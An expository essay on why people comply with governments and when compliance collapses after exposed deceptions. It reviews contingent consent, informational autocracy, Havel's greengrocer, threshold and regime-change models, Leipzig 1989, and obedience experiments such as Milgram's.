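We can't predict what people will do after a deception comes out without knowing why they were cooperating. The American political scientist Margaret Levi began by studying tax. In the Berggruen Institute's *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she recalls that she had expected economic costs to explain why tax systems differ so much, from ancient Rome to modern Australia. She concluded that the larger problem was political. No ruler can force everyone to pay, however many soldiers and police he uses. He needs "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people feel some obligation to pay but do so only under certain conditions, such as the government being reliable. It is only "quasi" voluntary because the state punishes the evaders it catches.

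The argument starts from the fact that one person's tax makes almost no difference to what a government can do. A purely selfish person would therefore pay only if she expected inspectors to catch her, and no government can afford enough inspectors for that. Governments rely instead on contingent consent. Penalties help sustain that consent by assuring willing payers that others are paying too. If people stop believing this, or stop trusting the government to keep its word, some will look for ways to avoid paying, even though the penalties have not changed.

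Military service is a harder test, because no benefit a soldier gets from a war could outweigh dying in it. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, Levi (1998) therefore explained consent by fairness. She argued that most citizens of democracies, most of the time, are more likely to consent if they believe that both the government and other citizens are treating them fairly. This contingent consent explains how the same person can volunteer for one war and refuse to fight in another.

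*Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (2009) distinguishes quasi-voluntary compliance from fully voluntary acts such as voting, volunteering for the army or helping to solve community problems. Levi, Sacks and Tyler expect perceived legitimacy to increase both. If they are right, an exposed deception should reduce the fully voluntary acts first, because people can stop them without risking a penalty. A government could lose most of its volunteers and informants while its tax revenue hardly changed.

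A government must be honest to keep contingent consent, but Levi (2022) argues in *Trustworthy Government* that willing compliance also requires it to demonstrate competence. She gives some groups' refusal to follow COVID safety rules as an example of what happens when public confidence is missing. If the government in the flood example had built weak walls through incompetence, the households might have trusted it no more than if it had cheated them.

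Contingent consent also explains why a broken promise matters to people it did not harm. A family on a hill above the river pays no levy, and no flood could reach them. But they pay income tax, and the government has made them promises about that money which they cannot check. The false certificates give them reason to doubt those promises. The family may also expect the river households to respond by evading tax, which would weaken the family's own belief that others are doing their share.

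A made-up example shows how much one exposure can reduce trust. Suppose the family thinks there is a 90% chance that the government is reliable, and that a scandal like this would come to light under 5% of reliable governments and 50% of unreliable ones. By Bayes' rule, the scandal lowers that chance to (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 47%. A cynical neighbour who started at 20% ends at about 2%. The family's trust drops by 43 percentage points and the neighbour's by only 18, and the neighbour was probably already paying out of fear. On this reasoning, exposure damages a trusted institution more than a distrusted one, but the government can win back some trust by giving people contrary evidence, for example by prosecuting the officials responsible and rebuilding the walls.

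### Deception that stabilises rule

Some rulers stay in power because they deceive people well. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to ones based on manipulating information. The new dictators convince the public that they are competent rather than terrorising it, and they censor or buy off the educated people who know better. *Informational Autocrats* finds that violence has declined in recent autocracies and that governments now try to hide the repression that remains. These rulers may still use considerable violence against ethnic insurgents, and they disguise their reasons for punishing journalists.

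*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model of how this can work. Citizens cannot directly observe whether their leader is competent. They judge from their living standards, state propaganda, and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or co-opting the elite, but the money comes from taxes, which lower the living standards by which people judge him. An incompetent leader can therefore survive as long as the economy doesn't suffer too large a shock.

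This is a serious objection to the idea that deception makes power fragile. It is a much weaker objection to the causal claim, since citizens in the model do turn on the leader when they see through his deception. However, they are reacting to his incompetence. A leader whom everyone catches lying but still considers competent could survive in this model but would lose support in Levi's.

Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, thought that power could do more than spread false news. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he observed that people exercise power by winning open disputes and by keeping issues off the agenda. He described a third dimension of power, which shapes people's beliefs and wants so that they accept their place because they can imagine no alternative or think it natural. People in this position have no grievance to act on, and an observer may mistake their contentment for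 consent.

Beetham doubted that rulers can simply put beliefs into people's heads. People check what they hear against their own experience, and governments with near-total control of information have sometimes ended up with a public that believed nothing official. But he accepted a subtler version of Lukes's argument. A society that expects men and women to do different work brings up boys and girls differently, and the resulting differences then seem to prove that the division was natural. Mothers, who are themselves subordinate under the arrangement, do much of this upbringing. None of this requires anyone to lie, so there may be no deception to expose. In Beetham's view, such beliefs weaken when social change or the example of other countries shows that people could live differently. Even then, people need a way to talk to each other out of the rulers' reach before they can act.

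### Lies that nobody believes

Under Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled Syria for thirty years, official rhetoric praised the president as a father, a gallant knight and even the country's "premier pharmacist". In *Ambiguities of Domination*, the American political scientist Lisa Wedeen writes that most Syrians did not believe this, including the people who wrote it. *Acting "As If"* (Wedeen 2003) argues that the regime gained power by making people act as if they revered the president, whether or not they believed the rhetoric. It opens with a story Wedeen was told during her fieldwork, in which an officer ordered soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One said he had climbed a ladder of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand. By making the soldiers say such things in front of each other, the officer showed all of them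 how far they would go to obey.

Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, gives a related explanation for China, where people widely ridicule much of the official rhetoric. Only a strong state can impose a uniform message on a whole country, so even people who laugh at the message learn that the state is strong, and they can be deterred without being irrational. Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, uses such crude, heavy-handed ("hard") propaganda as a counterexample to the common view that propaganda works through irrationality.

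Some experimental evidence supports this. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports a survey experiment in which messages from a real Chinese campaign worsened people's opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. Huang expects this to help the regime in the short term and hurt it later, especially if its power to control people weakens. One might have expected a lower opinion of the regime to make people more willing to protest, though survey answers are only a rough guide to what they would do in the street.

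The effect also seems to depend on consistent messaging. China dropped its strict COVID controls in late 2022, soon after street protests against them, and state media began to defend the reopening. *Twisted Tongue*, a study of this reversal, finds that hard propaganda in favour of reopening deterred protest less, because it reinforced people's belief that the protesters had been right. Gentler messages that contradicted earlier ones lowered people's opinion of how the government had handled COVID.

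In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright Václav Havel (1978) described the same kind of compliance as it looks to an ordinary citizen, a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He displays the sign because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he refused, not because he cares about the workers of the world. Yet by accepting life within the lie, people like him "confirm the system, fulfil the system, make the system, are the system". Other shopkeepers put up the sign partly because he does.

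Wedeen and Huang argue that a lie nobody believes shows how strong the ruler is. Havel thought it also made the ruler vulnerable. An introduction to his essay in a collection of historical documents describes the participation of all citizens as both the system's greatest strength and its greatest weakness. If the system needs everyone to take part, a greengrocer who takes down his sign is a bigger threat than his position would suggest, and Havel counted that refusal as opposition. He knew the greengrocer would be punished with a worse job, lower pay and trouble for his children's education. His argument explains why open refusal is dangerous to such a system, but it doesn't establish how many people will risk it.

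### What each theory predicts after exposure

Williams and Rawls asked what gives rulers a right to obedience, so continued obedience after a scandal does not refute their theories. The other theories make predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Theory | What should follow exposure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Levi: contingent consent | Willing contributors withdraw, including people whom the deception did not harm | Only the direct victims react |
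| Beetham: loss of justification | Rulers need more force to get the same obedience, and people work less well | Work and discipline hold up without extra force |
| Guriev and Treisman: informational autocracy | People turn on the leader if they conclude that he is incompetent | They turn on a leader whom they still think competent |
| Lukes: the third dimension of power | Little changes, because people still see the arrangement as natural | One revelation quickly turns them against the whole arrangement |
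| Huang and Wedeen: display of strength | Little changes while the state looks strong, because people already knew | Mass refusal starts while the state looks as strong as ever |
| Havel: living within the lie | The news itself changes little, but visible refusals encourage others | Open refusals spread no further, even when many people see them |

Several of these predictions can hold in the same country, because people comply for different reasons. After a scandal, a government might lose volunteers while frightened taxpayers keep paying. Where many people hide their real views (preference falsification), the reaction also depends on what they learn about one another. Huang's respondents thought worse of the regime but became less willing to protest, so a fall in trust after a scandal is weak evidence that people will stop cooperating. Researchers also need to measure what people do, such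 as whether they pay taxes, enlist, report crimes or turn up for work.

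## Models of why people comply in public and then stop together

Someone who has stopped believing in a government may still obey it if he expects, like the followers of Hume's usurper, to be alone in refusing. A shopkeeper who closes his shop in protest could lose his licence if he acts alone, but officials can hardly punish every shopkeeper in a city if they all close. Social scientists have used formal models of such choices to explain how obedience can outlast belief for decades and then collapse within weeks.

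### A hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A threshold reflects everything the person stands to gain or lose, not just anger. A teacher without a permanent post would probably have a higher threshold for striking than an equally angry colleague who has one.

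In a simple example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one. An observer would probably think that the two crowds held very different opinions, although they differ by only one person.

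People in the second crowd could lose a great deal of faith in the government without acting on it. Suppose a scandal halves the threshold of everyone who started at 3 or more. The lowest of those 97 thresholds is now 1.5, so a single rioter still isn't enough to get anyone else to join. If the scandal instead lowers only one person's threshold, from 2 to 1, all 100 people riot.

Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. If a share r has joined by one moment, F(r) will have joined by the next, and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how much thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but just above that value nearly everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so a poll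 of average opinion would give the same result for both.

Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city. A crowd of 100 with one person at each threshold would all riot. But 37% of randomly formed crowds of that size would contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% would contain one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter.

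### Hidden opinions

In Granovetter's model, people can see who is rioting, but they may not know who would like to. The economist Timur Kuran built his theory of revolution on preference falsification, in which people publicly misrepresent what they privately want. In the model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. The more supporters a side has, the greater the rewards for supporting it, but people also dislike misrepresenting their views. When choosing a side, they ignore whether a revolution would improve their lives, because one person's support hardly affects whether it happens.

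In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government. If people expect the opposition to have less than 20% of public support, joining it isn't worthwhile and its support falls back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, the most discontented switch, which makes switching worthwhile for others, until everyone has changed sides. These shares are weighted by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

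An exposed deception could make people in such a country dislike the government more, or it could change what they believe about each other. In Kuran's example, a rise in private discontent lowers the tipping point from 20% to 15%, but everyone still supports the government in public. A fifth of the population now privately favours the opposition's programme in full, yet none of them gains by going first. If the exposure instead convinces people that more than 20% secretly support the opposition, the government's support collapses even if nobody has become angrier. This works only where enough people are already discontented. In another of Kuran's examples, no change in expectations could start a revolution.

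Kuran's main evidence is that even people with excellent information and a great deal at stake misjudged the public before revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. These errors don't prove that Iranians had been hiding their views, because the forecasters would have been just as surprised if opinion had changed quickly.

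### Knowing what others know

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) studied what people need to know about each other before they can act together. In one example, a man and a woman who work together are on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the shout, but the man may stay on the bus if he cannot tell whether the woman heard it. Even seeing her look up may not be enough, because she may not know that he heard it too. They need common knowledge, which means that both know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

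Suppose everyone in a ministry receives an anonymous letter proving that the minister has faked the accident figures. Each official knows about the fraud but may think he is the only one. If someone reads the letter aloud at a staff meeting, the officials learn that all their colleagues know too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes how announcing a fact that everyone already knows can have this effect. This effect would explain why censors, as Chwe observes, usually crack down hardest on public communication.

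A study of a radio soap opera about violence against women provides some evidence. According to Chwe's account, published by Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, the programme had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it alone at home, but it did affect the attitudes of people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. However, attitudes are easier to change than obedience to a government that punishes dissent.

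Whether people revolt also depends on who knows whom. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois present an example of Chwe's in which each of four people will revolt only if at least three of them do, counting himself. Each knows this only about his friends. If the friendships form a square, nobody revolts. Person 1 knows that persons 2 and 4 would join a revolt of three, but he knows nothing about person 3, who is opposite him. As far as he knows, person 3 might never revolt, and then person 2 would have no reason to expect three people to take part. If three of the four are all friends with one another, those three revolt, because each knows that the other two have the same information.

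Chwe (1996) argues that bandwagon models such as Granovetter's, in which people join one after another, overstate how fragile collective action is. In Granovetter's second crowd, every person would riot if the other 99 did. If they could openly tell each other this, they could all start at once, and it would not matter that nobody was willing to go second. A ruler who fears this has reason to stop people from meeting as well as to control the news.

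Common knowledge can also keep people obedient. Chwe argues that public ceremonies help sustain existing authority because everyone who attends can see everyone else taking part. Lisa Wedeen's story of the Syrian soldiers who had to recount flattering dreams in front of one another fits his argument.

### How weak a regime must be to fall

*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) explains that economists study bank runs, currency attacks and revolutions with the same kind of model. In these "regime-change games", the existing arrangement falls if enough people attack it. The simplest version shows how much a regime's survival depends on what its functionaries expect each other to do.

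Suppose a regime has strength θ and falls if the share A of its functionaries who defect is at least θ. A functionary who defects gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives, where c, between 0 and 1, is the harm from defecting. One who stays gets 0. If everyone knew that θ was, say, 0.5, they could either all defect because each expected the others to defect, or all stay because each expected the others to stay.

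In practice, nobody knows exactly how strong a regime is. Let each functionary see an estimate x equal to θ plus a random error, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Assume also a flat prior, meaning that before seeing their estimates they consider every strength equally likely. The uncertainty removes the double outcome:

1. Functionaries defect if their estimate is below some cutoff x*. The share who defect is then Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Weaker regimes lose more people, so there is a strength θ* at which a regime loses just enough to fall: Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.
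2. A functionary whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent between defecting and staying. If she thinks the regime will fall with probability p, defecting is worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c, which equals p − c. Staying is worth 0, so p = c.
3. From her point of view, θ is normally distributed around x*. The probability that it is below θ* is Φ((θ* − x*)/σ), which equals 1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ). By step 1, this is 1 − θ*.
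4. Therefore 1 − θ* = c, and θ* = 1 − c.

Regimes with θ below 1 − c fall, and stronger ones survive. With c = 0.4, the limit is 0.6.

Exposing a deception might make people value the regime's fall more, which would lower c, the cost of defecting relative to the gain. Suppose σ is 0.05 and c drops from 0.4 to 0.3, which raises the limit from 0.6 to 0.7. In a regime with strength 0.65, the share of functionaries who defect rises from 23% to 94%. In one with strength 0.9, almost nobody defects before or after the exposure, although its functionaries may be just as disgusted.

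### When each refusal matters less

The model can also illustrate what happens when a regime becomes less dependent on its functionaries, though this extension is not a finding about any real government. Suppose each defection removes only a fraction d of the support that it once did, perhaps because machines now do part of the work. The regime then falls if dA ≥ θ.

The condition in step 1 becomes dΦ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*. Steps 2 and 3 still require Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) to equal 1 − c, because the payoffs have not changed. So θ* = d(1 − c). With c = 0.4:

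| Support removed by each defection (d) | Regimes fall below this strength (θ*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 |

At d = 0.25, a regime with strength 0.2 survives, although it would have fallen easily at d = 1. Its functionaries are no more loyal, since 60% of them still defect at the limit, but they take only 15% of the regime's support with them. If d is smaller than θ, the regime survives even if they all defect.

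The illustration assumes that all functionaries matter equally. A government that replaced its clerks with software might depend much less on clerks and more on a few engineers, and a single d cannot represent both levels of dependence.

The payoffs are a more serious weakness, because they give nothing to people who stay in their jobs while others bring the regime down. In reality, those people would also live under the new government, so each has a reason to let others take the risk. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann showed that self-interest need not rule out all participation. In an example from her paper *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), ten people each know their own cost of joining a revolt, which succeeds if at least three join. There are three equilibria, in which each person's probability of joining is 0%, about 4% or about 28%. In the 28% equilibrium, each person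 also has a 28% chance of making the difference between success and failure. That chance would be tiny in a crowd of 100,000, and Lohmann acknowledged that such large crowds are hard for this kind of theory to explain.

### Propaganda about strength

A regime can also try to change its functionaries' and citizens' estimates of its strength. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models propaganda that, taken at face value, makes the regime seem stronger than it is. People misjudge one another's opinions, as in the earlier models, but also how hard the regime would be to overthrow, and so how likely others are to try.

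The citizens in the model are fully rational and know that the regime may be manipulating what they see. Propaganda can still work because they cannot tell how much of the regime's apparent strength is real. A weaker regime that uses a lot of propaganda may look the same as a very strong one. In an earlier version of the paper, Edmond (2007) found that propaganda helps the regime when citizens' information is precise enough, because propaganda exploits differences in their beliefs.

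Exposing the regime's use of propaganda would not change these citizens' behaviour, because they already assume it. They would need evidence of the regime's actual strength. The model also predicts that more information can help a regime that can manipulate it, whereas more reliable information can hurt the regime. In the 2011 version, Edmond calculated that a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity, in the opposite direction. An information revolution that increased both by the same percentage would therefore reduce the regime's chances of surviving. This result is difficult to apply because there is no obvious way to measure the reliability of a country's news as a percentage.

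Governments also reveal information through their actions. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov 2025) models a policymaker who can intervene early to make an attack less attractive. When people's private information is fairly imprecise, this signal helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position. The government may have been in a weak position at Vorkuta, since more of the camp joined the strike after hearing of its concessions.

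### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany had many of the features that these models describe. In June 1953, 500,000 people joined a revolt, which the state put down by force. According to Lohmann, there were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. Kuran argues in *Now out of Never* (1991) that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, by hiding their dislike of their governments, and that this gave those governments "an aura of invincibility".

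The demonstrations that ended this quiet began in Leipzig. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the crowd at St Nicholas Church on Monday 4 September 1989 at around 1,200. Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations from 25 September to 18 December. Common estimates of turnout are several thousand on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 100,000 a week later. Lohmann puts the peak at over 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

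Granovetter's model would produce this growth if each crowd were large enough to bring in the next group of people. Dale's *Who were ‘the people’?* quotes a demonstrator whose memory also fits the model: he walked into the crowd alone, saw police and felt no fear. But the crowds could also have grown because people were changing their minds about the government, or because they had decided that protest was no longer dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had already made the Soviet Union less likely to send in tanks, as it had in 1953.

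Lohmann's own explanation gives more weight to people changing their minds. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, held in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each crowd publicly revealed some of what people had privately known about how bad the regime was. The demonstrations then slowly died out as there was less left to reveal. Granovetter's simplest model cannot explain that decline, because people in it never stop participating once they join.

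Common knowledge probably helped as well. Everyone in Leipzig knew the day and the place, so people could turn up together without an invitation. Lohmann thought that opinion polls had a negligible effect on the revolution because most of the public did not know the results. A crowd in the city centre, by contrast, is easy to see, and its members have shown that they are willing to take a risk.

Deception played some part in the East German protests. The Christian Science Monitor's *What's the tipping point for revolution?* names the apparent falsification of elections as a spark. Those local elections took place in May, about four months before the Monday crowds began to grow, and East Germans already distrusted the official news. The false result may well have turned more people against the government, but most of them kept obeying it through the summer.

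### The decision not to shoot

On 9 October, the outcome depended on the state's police, soldiers and factory militias waiting in Leipzig. Many people in the city feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June, but the armed men let the march pass. According to the publisher's summary of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a study by Opp, Voss and Gern, no group organised the crowd, and neither the government nor the military tried to crack down on it.

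By most accounts, local officials made the decision, partly by default. Three of the city's party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Leipzig's acting party chief telephoned Berlin for instructions but received no answer before most of the march had passed. The commanders on the spot told their men to hold back unless the crowd attacked them.

The size of the crowd must have influenced these officials, since dispersing 70,000 people would have meant far more bloodshed than dispersing a few thousand. But the simple models take the risk of protesting as given, and in Leipzig it depended on what a few men decided that evening. If they had ordered their forces to shoot and the forces had obeyed, the protest might have ended as the 1953 uprising did, even though the population and its opinions were the same. After the officials held back, people who had stayed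 home out of fear had evidence that the next march would be safer. The regime-change model leaves this out because everyone in it decides once, at the same moment.

Researchers also asked demonstrators directly why they had joined. In late 1990, Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, and a large percentage said they had believed their own actions were politically influential. Lohmann objected that respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and might have answered very differently if it had failed. This strong objection applies to most interviews with successful revolutionaries.

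### Why the date is hard to predict

Thresholds are private, and people may not know their own until they face the choice. Granovetter described an attempt by David Dozier to predict them using data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted birth control. Dozier worked out how thresholds related to women's characteristics in 18 villages and used this to predict the outcome in the other five. Where those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, many of the predictions came close to 100% accuracy. However, he could not have measured some of the characteristics before the events he was predicting. Forecasting a revolt is harder, because people have reason to lie to the researcher and because thresholds depend on the situation, so those in one protest are a poor guide to those in the next.

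Kuran thought that forecasts of revolution would keep failing, and that historians would keep making revolutions look inevitable afterwards because the upheaval reveals grievances that people had hidden. His theory is difficult to test because a quiet country fits it whether its people are content or merely silent, and the best-known cases leave out regimes that looked just as vulnerable but survived. Anonymous surveys taken before a crisis would be a better test than people's memories afterwards. They could show that a government has less support than it seems to, but not who would act once someone else had.

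## Experiments on obeying people and algorithms

An experimenter can create an authority, change one thing about it and record who obeys. This can isolate a cause, which interviews with successful revolutionaries cannot do. However, participants in most experiments risk only a little money or an hour of discomfort, far less than people who defy a real government.

### Enforcers whom people have chosen

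Ugandan farmers who sell their coffee together can bargain for a better price, but each may be tempted to sell to a passing trader instead. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, used a game with a similar conflict to test whether people cooperate more under an enforcer they have elected. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, describes the game in full. About 1,540 members of 50 farmers' associations played it in groups of 8 to 12. In each round, every player received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly decided how many to put in a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among the group. In a group of ten, a player got back a fifth of each coin she contributed, so a selfish player would contribute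 nothing. But if everyone contributed all their coins, they would all double their money.

Some groups played six rounds without punishment. In the others, one player became a monitor after the second round and could spend one coin to take three from a player who had contributed too little. About half of these groups chose the monitor by lottery and the rest by secret ballot. The monitor earned nothing from higher contributions.

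Players with a randomly chosen monitor contributed 15% more than players with none, and players with an elected monitor contributed 25% more. Electing the monitor rather than choosing one at random therefore raised contributions by about 9%. Nearly all of this difference was present in the first round with a monitor, before any monitor had punished anyone. Players also responded more to punishment from an elected monitor, raising their next contribution by almost one coin, compared with 0.57 coins after punishment from a random monitor.

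Elected monitors do not seem to have been better at the job than randomly chosen ones. Voters favoured men and people with more money and education, but Grossman found that these characteristics did not predict how much the group contributed. The elected monitors had also contributed less than the random ones in the opening rounds, and the two kinds punished about equally often when they faced similar contributions. Grossman concluded that the vote gave monitors legitimacy. This is plausible, but the game did not measure whether players believed that the monitor had a right to punish them. The vote may also have made players expect each other to contribute more, which would raise contributions through contingent consent.

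In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) compared how the farmers behaved in the game with how they behaved in their real associations. Grossman estimated that farmers who knew how their manager had been elected were about 12 percentage points more likely to have sold coffee through the association. But farmers who sell through it have more opportunity to learn how it works, so this result doesn't establish that the manager's legitimacy caused them to cooperate.

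How enforcers are paid also affects whether people help them. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) reports a laboratory game in which an "authority" could punish one "citizen" after seeing what everyone had contributed. The other citizens then chose whether to help or hinder the authority, as bystanders might help or mislead police looking for a suspect. Some authorities received a fixed salary and others kept the penalties they collected. When citizens could see the authority's decisions clearly, they were more willing to help a salaried authority, even after the researchers allowed for the citizens' own financial incentives. Less transparency reduced support for salaried authorities but not for those who kept the penalties. One likely reason is that citizens who cannot see an enforcer's decisions cannot tell whether he is impartial, and they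 already doubted the impartiality of those who kept the penalties.

An experiment in Liberia in which leaders did the punishing had a similar result. *Punishment*, a review of why people and animals punish, reports that the leaders' punishments increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from punishing.

### Fair treatment by the police

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argued that police officers, though rarely elected, can earn legitimacy by treating people fairly, a theory known as procedural justice. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* summarises the argument that consistent and even-handed treatment persuades people that an authority shares their values, which makes them want to obey and help it. Most of the support for the theory comes from surveys. *A Network Approach to Compliance* describes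 a large body of research in which people who see the rules and the authorities as legitimate also comply more.

In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that nobody had yet established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Someone's upbringing or neighbourhood could produce this correlation by affecting both their opinion of the police and whether they break the law. People who break the law may also provoke worse treatment, or remember their treatment as worse. Researchers can deal with these problems by randomly choosing who is treated fairly.

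Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues ran an experiment in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random for breath tests. At 30 of 60 roadside operations, officers followed a script that had them explain that the stops were random, ask for the driver's views and thank the driver. Drivers who heard the script judged the encounter fairer and thought somewhat better of the police in general. But only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and they may not have been typical.

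Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford repeated the experiment with road police in Scotland over the winter of 2013–14, but drivers stopped by officers who had received the new instructions were less satisfied and trusted those officers less. Their view of the legitimacy of the police did not change. When the researchers later investigated why, they found that managers had explained the project badly and that some officers felt their superiors were treating them unfairly. The script also changed the usual stop a great deal in Queensland, where a breath test normally took well under a minute, whereas Scottish officers were probably already talking to drivers at some length. The two trials are therefore a better test of a set of instructions than of fairness itself. Neither trial tracked whether drivers broke fewer laws afterwards.

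A larger American trial, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), did measure crime. It randomly divided 28 officers and 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, into two groups. Officers in one group took a five-day course on giving people a voice, being neutral, showing respect and making their good motives clear. The others had half a day on patrol tactics and data collection. Observers who rode along on 129 shifts, without knowing which training each officer had received, saw fairer behaviour from those who had taken the course. Those officers also made many fewer arrests. Over the nine-month experiment, recorded crime on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets.

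Residents of these streets became less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. *Enhancing Procedural Justice in Hot Spots Policing* (2022), a National Policing Institute brief on the trial, reports "Improved Community Views Towards Police" on its title page, but views improved only on the questions about harassment and force.

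This fits poorly with Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment improves behaviour by raising legitimacy. The surveys may have missed a small rise in legitimacy. The trial's own officers accounted for only about half of the police time on their streets, so residents also met many officers without the training, and in Houston the pandemic meant the final survey had to be done by telephone and reached only 109 people. The fall in crime is also uncertain evidence of better behaviour, because it is measured by crimes the police recorded, and officers who make fewer arrests may record fewer crimes. The trial is good evidence that training can change how officers behave, but weaker evidence that the public then becomes more obedient, and it does not settle Nagin and Telep's question.

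The legitimacy of the police may depend as much on which acts they punish as on how politely they do it. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports experiments in which participants read about an authority punishing someone for an act that the participants either approved or disapproved of. In one experiment, with about 400 people, those who read about punishment for an act they found acceptable thought the authority less legitimate and said they were more willing to do the same thing themselves. Yet people will accept some decisions they dislike. A survey experiment in *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2005) found that Americans were more willing to accept an unwelcome policy from the Supreme Court than from Congress. Both studies measured what people said they would accept or do.

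### When colleagues refuse

Police officers, soldiers and clerks also have to decide whether to obey orders that may harm somebody else. Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on this at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. The participants had answered an advertisement for a study of memory. The experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

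Milgram then changed the situation in various ways:

| Version | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 65% |
| The same, in a run-down office with no visible link to Yale | 48% |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does a supporting task | 93% |

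*An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* explains that Milgram rented an office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, under the name "Research Associates of Bridgeport" to test whether people would obey an institution less legitimate than Yale. Nearly half still did, so Yale's prestige accounts for only part of the obedience.

Colleagues made a much bigger difference. In one version, the participant worked alongside two actors who he thought were ordinary volunteers. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210, and 36 of the 40 participants then stopped before the end. They had seen that people could refuse without anything terrible happening to them. A single refusal may not be enough. In 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In the basic version, 70% of participants were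 ready to go further, compared with 63% of those who first watched one other person refuse, which was not a significant difference. Granovetter's thresholds would fit this pattern, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show that the second refusal made the difference.

The last row of the table describes the job of many functionaries. A clerk who prepares a list of people for arrest doesn't make the arrests, and Milgram's participants found it easy to continue when somebody else gave the shocks. This supports Roger Berkowitz's view that programmers and electricians would find it easier than soldiers to serve a violent state.

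Milgram's archive at Yale has given critics reason to doubt his exact percentages. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often went well beyond the four prompts in his script, so some participants faced far more pressure than others. Many participants also suspected the shocks were fake. Perry and three colleagues analyzed the participants' questionnaires in 2020 and found that those who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. If they are right, Milgram's figures overstate how many people will knowingly hurt someone on command. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are more reliable if the pressure and suspicion were similar in each, but nobody can be sure they were.

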